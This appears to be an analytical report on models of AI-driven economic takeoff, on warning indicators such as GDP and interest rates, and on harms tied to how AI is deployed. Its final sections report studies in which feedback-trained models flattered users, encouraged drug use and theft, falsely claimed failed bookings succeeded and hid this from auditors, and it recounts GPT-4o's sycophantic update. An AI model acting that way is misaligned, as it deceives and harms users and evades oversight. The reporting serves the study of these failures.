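Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. If all cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn, making it infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, output would more than triple.

In this calculation, the accountants and programmers whose work AI takes over don't move into other jobs. If all of them could move into physical jobs and do them equally well, the physical workforce would double and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. Few accountants could become electricians in a year, but more could over a decade, so the long-run gain from work software should be larger than the first estimate.

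### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then model automation that leads to further automation. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They simulate one economy in which machines improve as fast as they have across private business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

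| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Income becomes infinite by about 2060 |

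On the slow path, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. It also makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people, so people living through the first half-century could not tell from growth figures which case they were in.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly automation feeds back into further automation. With their parameters it is roughly

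Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth eventually explodes unless some tasks always need people. That happens when x is above about 1.75%. Private business, at 1.7%, is almost exactly at the threshold, while retail is at 1.6%, car manufacturing at 2.4% and software at 3.2%. A small error in ChatGPT's estimates could therefore change the long-run forecast from fast growth to an explosion, though it would barely affect the next few decades.

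The fast path requires machines throughout the economy, including those that stack shelves and pour concrete, to improve as quickly as computers have. Investment that speeds up only chips and software isn't enough. But if improving robots becomes mainly a software problem, as OpenAI's reorganization suggests the company believes, machines that do physical work could improve at closer to software's pace.

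### GATE

In Epoch AI's more detailed *GATE* model (2025), investors pay for chips, data centers and research, which increase "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Using more effective compute for training lets AI do a wider range of tasks, while using more to run models provides more "digital workers" for tasks AI can already do. The extra output then pays for more AI.

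GATE is an interactive simulator, so users can get very different growth paths by changing the settings. The loop can make growth accelerate, but several things slow it down. Expanding quickly costs more than expanding gradually, energy may run short, and some resources, such as land, don't grow at all. If investors aren't sure how much computing power it takes to automate work, they should also invest less, which should make automation and growth more gradual.

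Its main simulations assume a planner who invests to maximize people's consumption over time. A venture fund that needs its money back in ten years may invest differently. One optional setting makes the planner undervalue research that mostly benefits others, so the planner invests too little in AI.

GATE models a single list of tasks that AI gradually takes over. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI product or between manual and cognitive work, and it has no trade-off between work and leisure. The planner decides how much to spend on computing, research and other capital, but a dollar of computing power has the same effect whether a real company would have used it to rank videos or to control a crane. GATE is therefore useful for studying investment in the general layer, but not for testing whether investors favor attention products.

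### Broad automation or automated research

Many leaders of AI companies expect AI to affect the world mainly by speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that automating ordinary work will matter more. It estimates that research and development explains only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in US output per hour since 1988, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

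The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. Epoch AI estimates that a 1% increase in labor raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Companies also keep only part of the benefit of their discoveries, which makes AI researchers less profitable than AI office workers.

These figures may understate what research contributes. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has improved it, and growth accounting credits much of the resulting gain to capital.

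Automated research could still matter more than the historical figures suggest if AI improves itself. Automated researchers could find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more automated researchers. Epoch AI doubts this could go on for long, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. It cites an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If the elasticity between ideas and experiments were the same, and the two had equal weight, unlimited ideas would increase research output only about fivefold. The true elasticity for AI research is unknown, and if it were 1 or more, this limit would disappear.

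Epoch AI also argues that AI will need broad abilities before it can fully automate research. A US government survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and Epoch classified only six as pure abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do all 14 could presumably do many other jobs too. On this view, most people will notice waves of automation disrupting ordinary workplaces before science speeds up dramatically.

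There are good reasons to think AI companies will automate their own research early. They choose where to direct their effort, they know the work well, and they have years of records of how their engineers do it. AI researchers are expensive, so even a costly AI system could be worth using instead. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in research than in surgery, because researchers can test many ideas and keep the best one. Few regulations require a human to do the work.

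Later events support this reply. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. It also compares an AI agent running a small shop to a child with a lemonade stand. So machines have taken over at least one important part of AI research before taking over shopkeeping. Choosing which experiments to run may still need people, and that could be the weak link.

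Even if broad automation adds more to GDP, automated research could matter more strategically. A country that used AI to design better chips, cyberattacks and weapons could gain a military advantage over its rivals while their economies looked much the same. This kind of takeoff would not show up in GDP figures, at least at first.

Trammell and Korinek take a position between the two sides. In their review of growth models, automating production alone greatly increases growth, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research speeds up that change but may not cause it on its own.

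### How growth can outrun bottlenecks

Weak links in research can be as restrictive as those in the wider economy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of spending. If a cancer laboratory spends 20% of its budget on machines, making them 1% better speeds up progress by only about 0.2%.

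The gains from automating *more* tasks are much larger. Suppose research tasks have an elasticity of 0.5, and AI starts out as expensive as people but becomes infinitely productive at a fraction γ of the tasks. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the people doing the rest. Under Jones's formula, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − γ)²

If γ is the share of tasks automated, research speeds up 4 times at γ = 50%, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, research speeds up another fourfold, so growth explodes despite bottlenecks if the halvings come quickly enough. That share halves about every 40 years at the private business rate in Jones and Tonetti's data, and about every 17 years at 4% a year, the rate they use for computers.

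Automation can move much faster in the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency for ideas to get harder to find.

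In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the result is best read as suggesting that growth would become extremely fast before something outside the model stopped it. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

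*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a task-based model to separate making AI cheaper from enabling it to do new tasks. Many models of AI research treat the two alike. If a laboratory can run twice as many copies of an AI system that can't operate a microscope, it still needs someone to operate the microscope. In a model that represents research as one quantity, the extra copies would count as progress toward automating the whole laboratory.

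Data can also remove weak links. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn to do more tasks as companies collect data, and companies keep investing in more machines. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but together they can make output grow without limit, even if machines and people can't easily replace each other at any given level of automation.

If this is right, where companies deploy AI affects what it will be able to do next. The model doesn't distinguish between data from warehouse robots and data from video feeds, but the difference seems important if physical tasks are the weak link.

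Faster research could also come in smaller steps. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models companies that combine ideas from different fields, where more distant combinations are riskier but more valuable if they work. A little AI makes distant combinations more attractive, but with enough AI, under some conditions, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that companies switch to safer, more incremental projects. This could make progress smoother even as inventions arrive more often.

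### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in which robots build factories and the factories build more robots. It doesn't need new inventions once AI can do human work. Today a company gains little from a second factory if it can't find workers for it, so people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could build the robots that work in them, investors could put far more of the output into expansion.

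Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy with these industries could reproduce itself if robots and AI did all the work. The calculation includes the cost of the robots. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

| Assumption | Time for production to double |
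|---|---|
| 2017 production methods, nearly all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, with machines run for today's hours | Just over 2 years |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

The third row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical version of his argument, and the last from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Part 1 notes that its one-year estimate is similar to others that assume full automation, including one by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought.

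These are growth rates for an economy that already consists mostly of mines, power plants and machine factories. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years after AI becomes capable enough. Electricity generation would double in about four years and then again in another two. During the early boom, the prices of physical goods would rise as investors competed for machinery and construction workers, and factories might hire more people for a while.

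Binder also considers the case where robots can't do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about 20-fold before labor ran short. Jones and Tonetti's calculation, in which workers don't move between tasks, gives a gain of only 3.6 times when AI becomes infinitely productive at 95% of tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can change jobs.

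The supply of chips could be a tighter limit. In the discussion of Part 1, one reader argued that chip manufacturing is so complex, and its equipment takes so long to get, that spending more might not speed it up enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't studied this bottleneck in detail. Chips could still limit growth despite their small share of capital, because a shortage of one essential component can hold up production.

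The fastest-growing economy mostly makes machines for making more machines, which consumers have little use for, so it is also unclear who would want all this output. Binder expects competition between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high. If people preferred to consume more, growth would be slower but still very fast by today's standards.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) use "automation breakaway" to mean the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can cover the cost of further automation. Before that point, automation depends partly on workers' savings, and it can reduce those savings by lowering workers' pay.

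Suppose continued automation costs $25 a year. Machines and AI earn $50, of which their owners save 40%, and workers earn $50 and save 10%. The owners' savings cover $20 of the cost, and the workers' savings cover the other $5. If machine income rises to $65, the owners save $26, which covers the full cost without the workers' savings. A robot maker that runs out of money before this point could delay the explosion even if its robots work.

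Binder's most important assumption is that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work and control machines well enough to do nearly all industrial work. Part 1 argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that this won't happen. This is largely fair, since growth also explodes on Jones and Tonetti's fast path once machines can do every task. But their explosion takes about 40 years because machines are slow to become capable of the last tasks, whereas Binder starts counting after AI can already do them.

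### Four ways to allocate the money

None of these models includes all four destinations, so comparing them means combining models that assume different things.

| Where most of the money goes | Model | Speed and smoothness | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention products | Rachel's leisure model; Jones and Tonetti's formula | Little direct growth, with no sudden change | The products are a small part of GDP and don't help automate other work |
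| Work software | Jones and Tonetti's formula | A fast start, then a slowdown | Physical work can't easily be replaced, and workers are slow to change jobs |
| Physical automation | Binder | Slow for several years, then very fast | AI can already do nearly all the work of running machines |
| General layer | GATE; Davidson and colleagues | Possibly the fastest and most abrupt | AI research doesn't run short of computing power, and AI quickly takes on new tasks |

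For attention products, Rachel estimates that ad-supported platforms take in a little under 0.9% of output. With that share, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinitely productive platforms would raise measured output by only about 0.4% at σ = 0.3. This figure leaves out the slow effect of shorter working hours on research and any general models that advertising revenue pays for.

Even perfect work software would, on its own, raise output by just under a fifth at the same elasticity. Companies can adopt it quickly, so much of that gain could arrive within a few years and look like the start of an explosion. Growth would then slow unless workers moved to other jobs or the software sped up research into robots.

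Physical automation has the same problem if cognitive work doesn't improve. If physical labor also accounts for a third of GDP, infinitely productive robots would add just under 20% to output too. Automating both kinds of labor would add 60%, considerably more than the separate gains combined. Binder gets much faster growth from robots because he assumes AI can already do the cognitive work and people will keep building more machines.

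The early stages of this path would be easy to see because robots need factories, power plants and mines. Slow growth in the first few years wouldn't show that the path had failed, since the economy would still be building the machines it needs for later growth.

The general layer is the hardest to forecast because the same spending could produce a better chatbot, the AI researcher in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, or a system that runs Binder's factories. In the Davidson simulation, most of the growth comes from software research, and other sectors need only 5% automation. If Epoch AI is right that experiments limit research, AI companies would first have to build many more chips, so progress would depend on construction crews and chip factories. The takeoff would then be slower and more visible, and money for physical automation would also help speed up AI research.

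## Economic indicators as warning signs

An economic indicator can give a false alarm about takeoff, for example if output jumps because companies build data centers that nobody ends up needing. It can also miss a real takeoff, perhaps because the biggest advances happen inside a laboratory that doesn't sell them. Which failure is more likely depends on where AI investment goes.

### Doubling times

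Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. He expects the same pattern earlier, with output doubling over eight years before it first doubles within two. Output doubles in eight years if it grows about 9% a year, and in four if it grows about 19%. At the recent rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years.

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares each economic doubling time with the one before. Since 1100, no doubling has been more than 2.7 times as fast as the previous one. Davidson calls a takeoff fast if the ratio reaches 4, and he puts the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%. A ratio of 8 could mean that the economy doubles in 24 years and then again in three.

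The test works better for classifying a takeoff afterward than for warning of one. In the invented economy, the AI-driven part starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3% a year. The first four-year doubling finishes only after about six years and nine months, when AI already produces nearly half of all output. If the AI-driven part quadruples every year instead, a one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling finishes, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate.

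In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic output at all, because people could lose the ability to steer AI well before or well after growth accelerates. He thinks before is more likely. Davidson agrees that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do, but he still uses GDP to measure AI's impact because it tracks military power and the world's capacity to produce things.

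### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) looks for early signs of a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year, and models how computers could cause one. If "information capital", such as computers and software, can easily replace workers, it earns a growing share of income as it improves. The economy then depends increasingly on its fastest-growing input. In his main simulation, the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, technology improves capital by 10% a year, and growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

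He derived six tests and applied them to data from before the current AI boom.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Unclear, since the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but 20% growth is still 80 years or more away |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
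| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but 20% growth is more than a century away |
| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | No |

Two of these indicators have newer readings. Productivity growth still isn't rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Capital's share of income, however, is rising. According to International Business Times, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

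In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches 80%. Everything except pay now makes up 50.4% of income, and at the trend he found, 0.47 percentage points a year, that would take another 63 years. (His definition of capital income differs somewhat, so this is only a rough update.)

This extrapolation could be badly wrong. At an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital income to labor income rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. For capital's share to go from 40% to 80%, that ratio must grow 6-fold, which requires about 7,800 times as much effective capital. That takes 94 years if effective capital grows 10% a year, but only about eight if it triples annually. A slow rise in capital's share is therefore reassuring only if information capital keeps growing slowly.

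The productivity test can also stay negative for a long time while a technology spreads. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam in American industry until 1920. Steam engines added only 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the first 20 years of data. The article still expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, so it doesn't treat slow adoption as inevitable.

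A fall in labor's share of income can be a false alarm, because the share also falls when companies gain market power or oil producers' profits rise.

### Interest rates

Financial markets might give an earlier warning, since investors try to anticipate growth instead of measuring it afterward. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expect transformative AI should push up real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A simplified version of the theory is

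r ≈ ρ + γg + p

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience and g is expected growth in consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2, expecting growth of 5% instead of 2% raises the real rate by 6 percentage points. Uncertainty about growth works the other way, because worried people save more.

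In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 3% in August 2026, near an 18-year high. Investors told Robertson that a leading cause of the rise was heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, twice their total for all of 2025. Borrowing to build data centers can raise interest rates whether or not the data centers prove transformative.

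The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because AI raises expected growth. They put more weight on inflation and government deficits.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

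*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day windows around AI releases, the estimated rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. News about government budgets explains at most about a fifth of it, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so ING could still be right about 2026.

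Investors may have been reacting to AI in a way the simple theory leaves out. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Investors differ in this model, and Andrews and Farboodi explain that good AI news can shift wealth toward people who own risky assets, so buyers of safe bonds expect to consume less. The economist Scott Sumner finds such models' assumptions about who gets the income implausible.

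Halperin still treats the market as a forecast. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March interview, he said growth could speed up dramatically in the long run but markets weren't expecting it in the next five or ten years, or maybe even 20. The formula also implies that the expected speed-up is small. With γ at 2, investors would be expecting only half a point of extra growth a year even if AI caused the whole one-point rise since 2020.

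When AI shares sold off in early November 2026, two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that the yield on ten-year borrowing starting in ten years did not. He concludes that deficits are holding up long-term yields. One week is weak evidence, though, and investors were worried about permits and regulation for data centers, which could slow construction without changing what anyone expects of AI in 2040.

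Share prices are no clearer as a warning sign. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against being displaced by AI. They would pay a high price for these stocks even if the chance of a singularity were small. Investment may be a better guide to growth expectations. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) finds that large technology companies' spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high but very uncertain expected growth.

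### Activity that GDP misses

If most AI investment goes to attention products, GDP will not capture much of what changes. To estimate how much it leaves out, economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a free product. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month in 2016, and about $38 in 2017.

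These sums look large for free products, but they add little to growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that counting Facebook's benefits, using an expanded measure called GDP-B, would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. Brynjolfsson and Collis later estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of value in 2024 beyond what they paid for it, or about a third of one percent of GDP. Leaving an attention product out of GDP could hide a takeoff only if the product were worth far more than Facebook.

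The value to users may even be negative. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. GDP doesn't show whether people love a product or feel unable to quit it alone.

Official statistics don't record how much AI contributes to research inside AI companies. This is a more serious gap, because a change in that contribution could matter a great deal for takeoff. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work doesn't mean doing all of it.

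Statisticians generally count research that a company does for itself as investment and value it at cost. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research this year and the same next year, but AI makes the second year's research five times as productive. The national accounts would record $10 billion in both years. The productivity gain would appear only when the lab sold better products or other companies used them to produce more. That could take a while if the lab kept its best systems for further research.

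Physical automation is much harder to hide. A company that wants 10,000 robots has to order motors and gearboxes, and whoever makes those may need new machine tools. Governments publish monthly figures on equipment orders and factory output, and utilities record how much electricity they sell. On Binder's path to an industrial explosion, electricity generation doubles in about four years, and the growth would be obvious by the second year.

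Data centers also need equipment and electricity, so rising demand for either doesn't necessarily mean that factories are being automated. US electricity statistics count most data centers as commercial customers, not industrial ones, so rising industrial use would be a better sign of automated factories than rising total demand. A rise in robot orders can also be a false alarm, for example if car makers are just replacing old machines.

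### Growth from building and growth from using

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). This was well above the second quarter's 2.2%, but quarterly growth varies a lot. In 2025, it was 4% in the second quarter and 0.2% in the fourth.

Much of the growth came from AI investment. The government's first estimate put total growth at 3.4%, with investment in computers and related equipment growing at an annual rate of 37.4% and software investment at 9.6%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that home building shrank by 3.3% as data centers competed with it for resources. Consumer spending grew by 3.8%, so AI wasn't the only cause of the growth.

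Building a data center raises GDP by less than the data center costs, because many of the parts are imported. If a company spends $100 million, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. "Core GDP", which covers consumer spending and private fixed investment, ignores trade and would count the full $100 million, so it is especially prone to false alarms during a construction boom. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that core GDP grew by 5.8% in the third quarter and cites a forecast that growth in both GDP and core GDP will slow to 2.9% in the fourth.

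Construction adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. S&P Global forecasts that technology companies' infrastructure spending will almost double in 2026. If spending stayed at that new level in 2027, it would add nothing to that year's growth, despite its size.

Growth from *using* AI should appear as more output per hour. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the past year, which gives little sign of a surge, though that figure could mask early gains. McElheran and colleagues found that factories adopting AI became less productive at first, while they reorganized. The figures are consistent with an economy that is building AI quickly but whose use of it hasn't yet changed total output much.

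Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, argued that the strategy of adding ever more data and chips must fail and that the data center bubble would pop. AI capabilities have risen quickly since then, so the technical prediction now looks wrong. The financial prediction could still come true, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

Investors might even do some good by overpaying for AI. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. In the model, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and these savings lower interest rates enough to support a large stock of capital. An economy that starts with little AI capital can't reach that larger stock if investors price everything correctly, but it can if they are too optimistic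 for long enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors wrongly believe AI capital earns an extra 6% a year. As they learn the truth, their estimate falls to 3% after four years and 2% after eight. At first, the boom continues only if they believe the extra return is at least 4%, but this threshold falls as companies install more capital. If it falls by 0.5 percentage points a year, it reaches zero in year eight, and share prices can then drop without undoing the transition. If it falls by only 0.2 percentage points a year, investors' estimate is below the threshold by year four, and the economy slides back.

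Investment and interest rates rise during the boom whether the transition eventually succeeds or the boom collapses, so neither indicates which will happen. If the transition succeeds, interest rates end up lower than they started, and wages rise while workers' share of income falls. Someone relying on interest rates would therefore see a warning during a boom that might collapse, but not after a successful transition.

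What the money buys probably matters more than it does in Caballero's model, which assumes that all capital wears out at the same rate. Chips need replacing much sooner than the buildings that house them. If prices fell in 2028 and nobody replaced the chips, most of the computing power would be gone by the mid-2030s.

### Indicators for each destination

The table describes how each indicator would probably behave if most AI money went to a given destination. The judgments are rough, and an indicator can be prone to both kinds of error.

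| Indicator | Attention products | Work software | Physical automation | General layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Missed alarm: free products barely count | Visible, but late | Visible | False alarm from construction, missed alarm for research inside labs |
| Output per hour | Missed alarm | Visible after companies reorganize | Visible after an early dip | Missed alarm until others use the models |
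| Pay's share of income | Mostly a missed alarm | Visible, with false alarms from other causes | Visible, with false alarms from other causes | False alarm if chip makers' profits jump |
| Real interest rates | Missed alarm | Unclear, since theories disagree | Unclear, with false alarms from borrowing | False alarm from borrowing |
| Equipment orders and industrial electricity use | Missed alarm | Missed alarm | Visible early | Construction visible, its purpose hidden |
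| AI's share of research at AI companies | Missed alarm | Visible for programming, if companies publish it | Missed alarm | Visible, if companies publish it |

GDP and productivity would work best as warning signs if investment goes to physical automation, which theory suggests is the slowest to start. Investment in the general layer could produce the most abrupt takeoff, and the best indicator for it is a number that AI companies can choose not to release. A government that wanted earlier warning would probably gain more from requiring companies to report that number than from improving GDP statistics.

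### Whether users notice

Some people argue that consumer products are a warning system. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so the public can see for itself what AI can do, which it couldn't if companies sold AI only to factories or kept it in laboratories. If this is right, spending on consumer products makes the public somewhat more aware of AI even when it adds little to growth.

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. Neither poll shows that using AI caused these concerns, since news coverage and films about dangerous robots may also contribute.

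Using AI doesn't seem to have taught people how fast it is improving. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and expert generalist forecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. Most people may miss the progress because they ask AI for everyday things. Few requests to the consumer version of ChatGPT are technical, and someone who wants a recipe will hardly notice that the latest model is much better at designing experiments.

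On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The general layer's research is the hardest to see, but the layer has produced one of the clearest public reactions to AI so far, mostly because of its buildings. A town that blocks a data center over its water use may slow AI down without learning anything about how capable AI is.

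Public concern is also hard to use as a signal of timing. If 73% of people are already concerned about survival, a sudden advance can't raise the figure much. A monthly survey of workers about which parts of their jobs AI has taken over would be more useful. It would detect changes caused by work software fairly early, but it would miss research inside a lab unless the lab's staff took part.

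## Experiments and incidents in each kind of deployment

A chatbot trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter them. A company that hands its code to a team of AI agents has to worry that the agents will cheat on tests, and a robotaxi company has to worry that its cars will hit pedestrians. Where the money goes therefore affects what can go wrong. It is harder to show that the way a product earns money causes the harm. Controlled experiments can test whether it does, but most incidents show only that something went wrong.

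### Training models for approval and attention

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to win thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by another AI model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and users rated it poorly if it admitted the error. The trained model encouraged the drug use and theft, and told users their failed bookings had gone through. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family showed the same pattern.

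The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change.

Some obvious fixes backfired. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success and started talking people out of their trips.

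The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behavior. The experiments show what training can do if a product has users like that, but not how many real people would reward bad behavior.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win over an audience. The models wrote competing sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The models then learned from the winning messages and the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked a sample of messages from before and after training for problems.

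| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

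El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation rate fell, so a model's posts can gain popularity without including more made-up facts. Every other rate rose, mostly by less than two percentage points, including those for sales pitches and campaign messages, so the problem isn't specific to products that make money from advertising.

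Later work has found similar results, though nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a leading commercial model from 2026. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model only to persuade can produce harmful behavior, and that safeguards can reduce it. *MemeEconomy* (2026) changed models' instructions instead of their training. All ten models tested chose harmful memes more often when under pressure to survive in a simulated economy, by 14.8 percentage points on average.

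*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in a chatbot with real users. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots often say flattering things. A model trained to earn those ratings could learn to flatter people without becoming more useful, so the team did not train directly on the ratings and used them only to help choose between candidate answers. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot therefore also has some reason to avoid training directly on user ratings.

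### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

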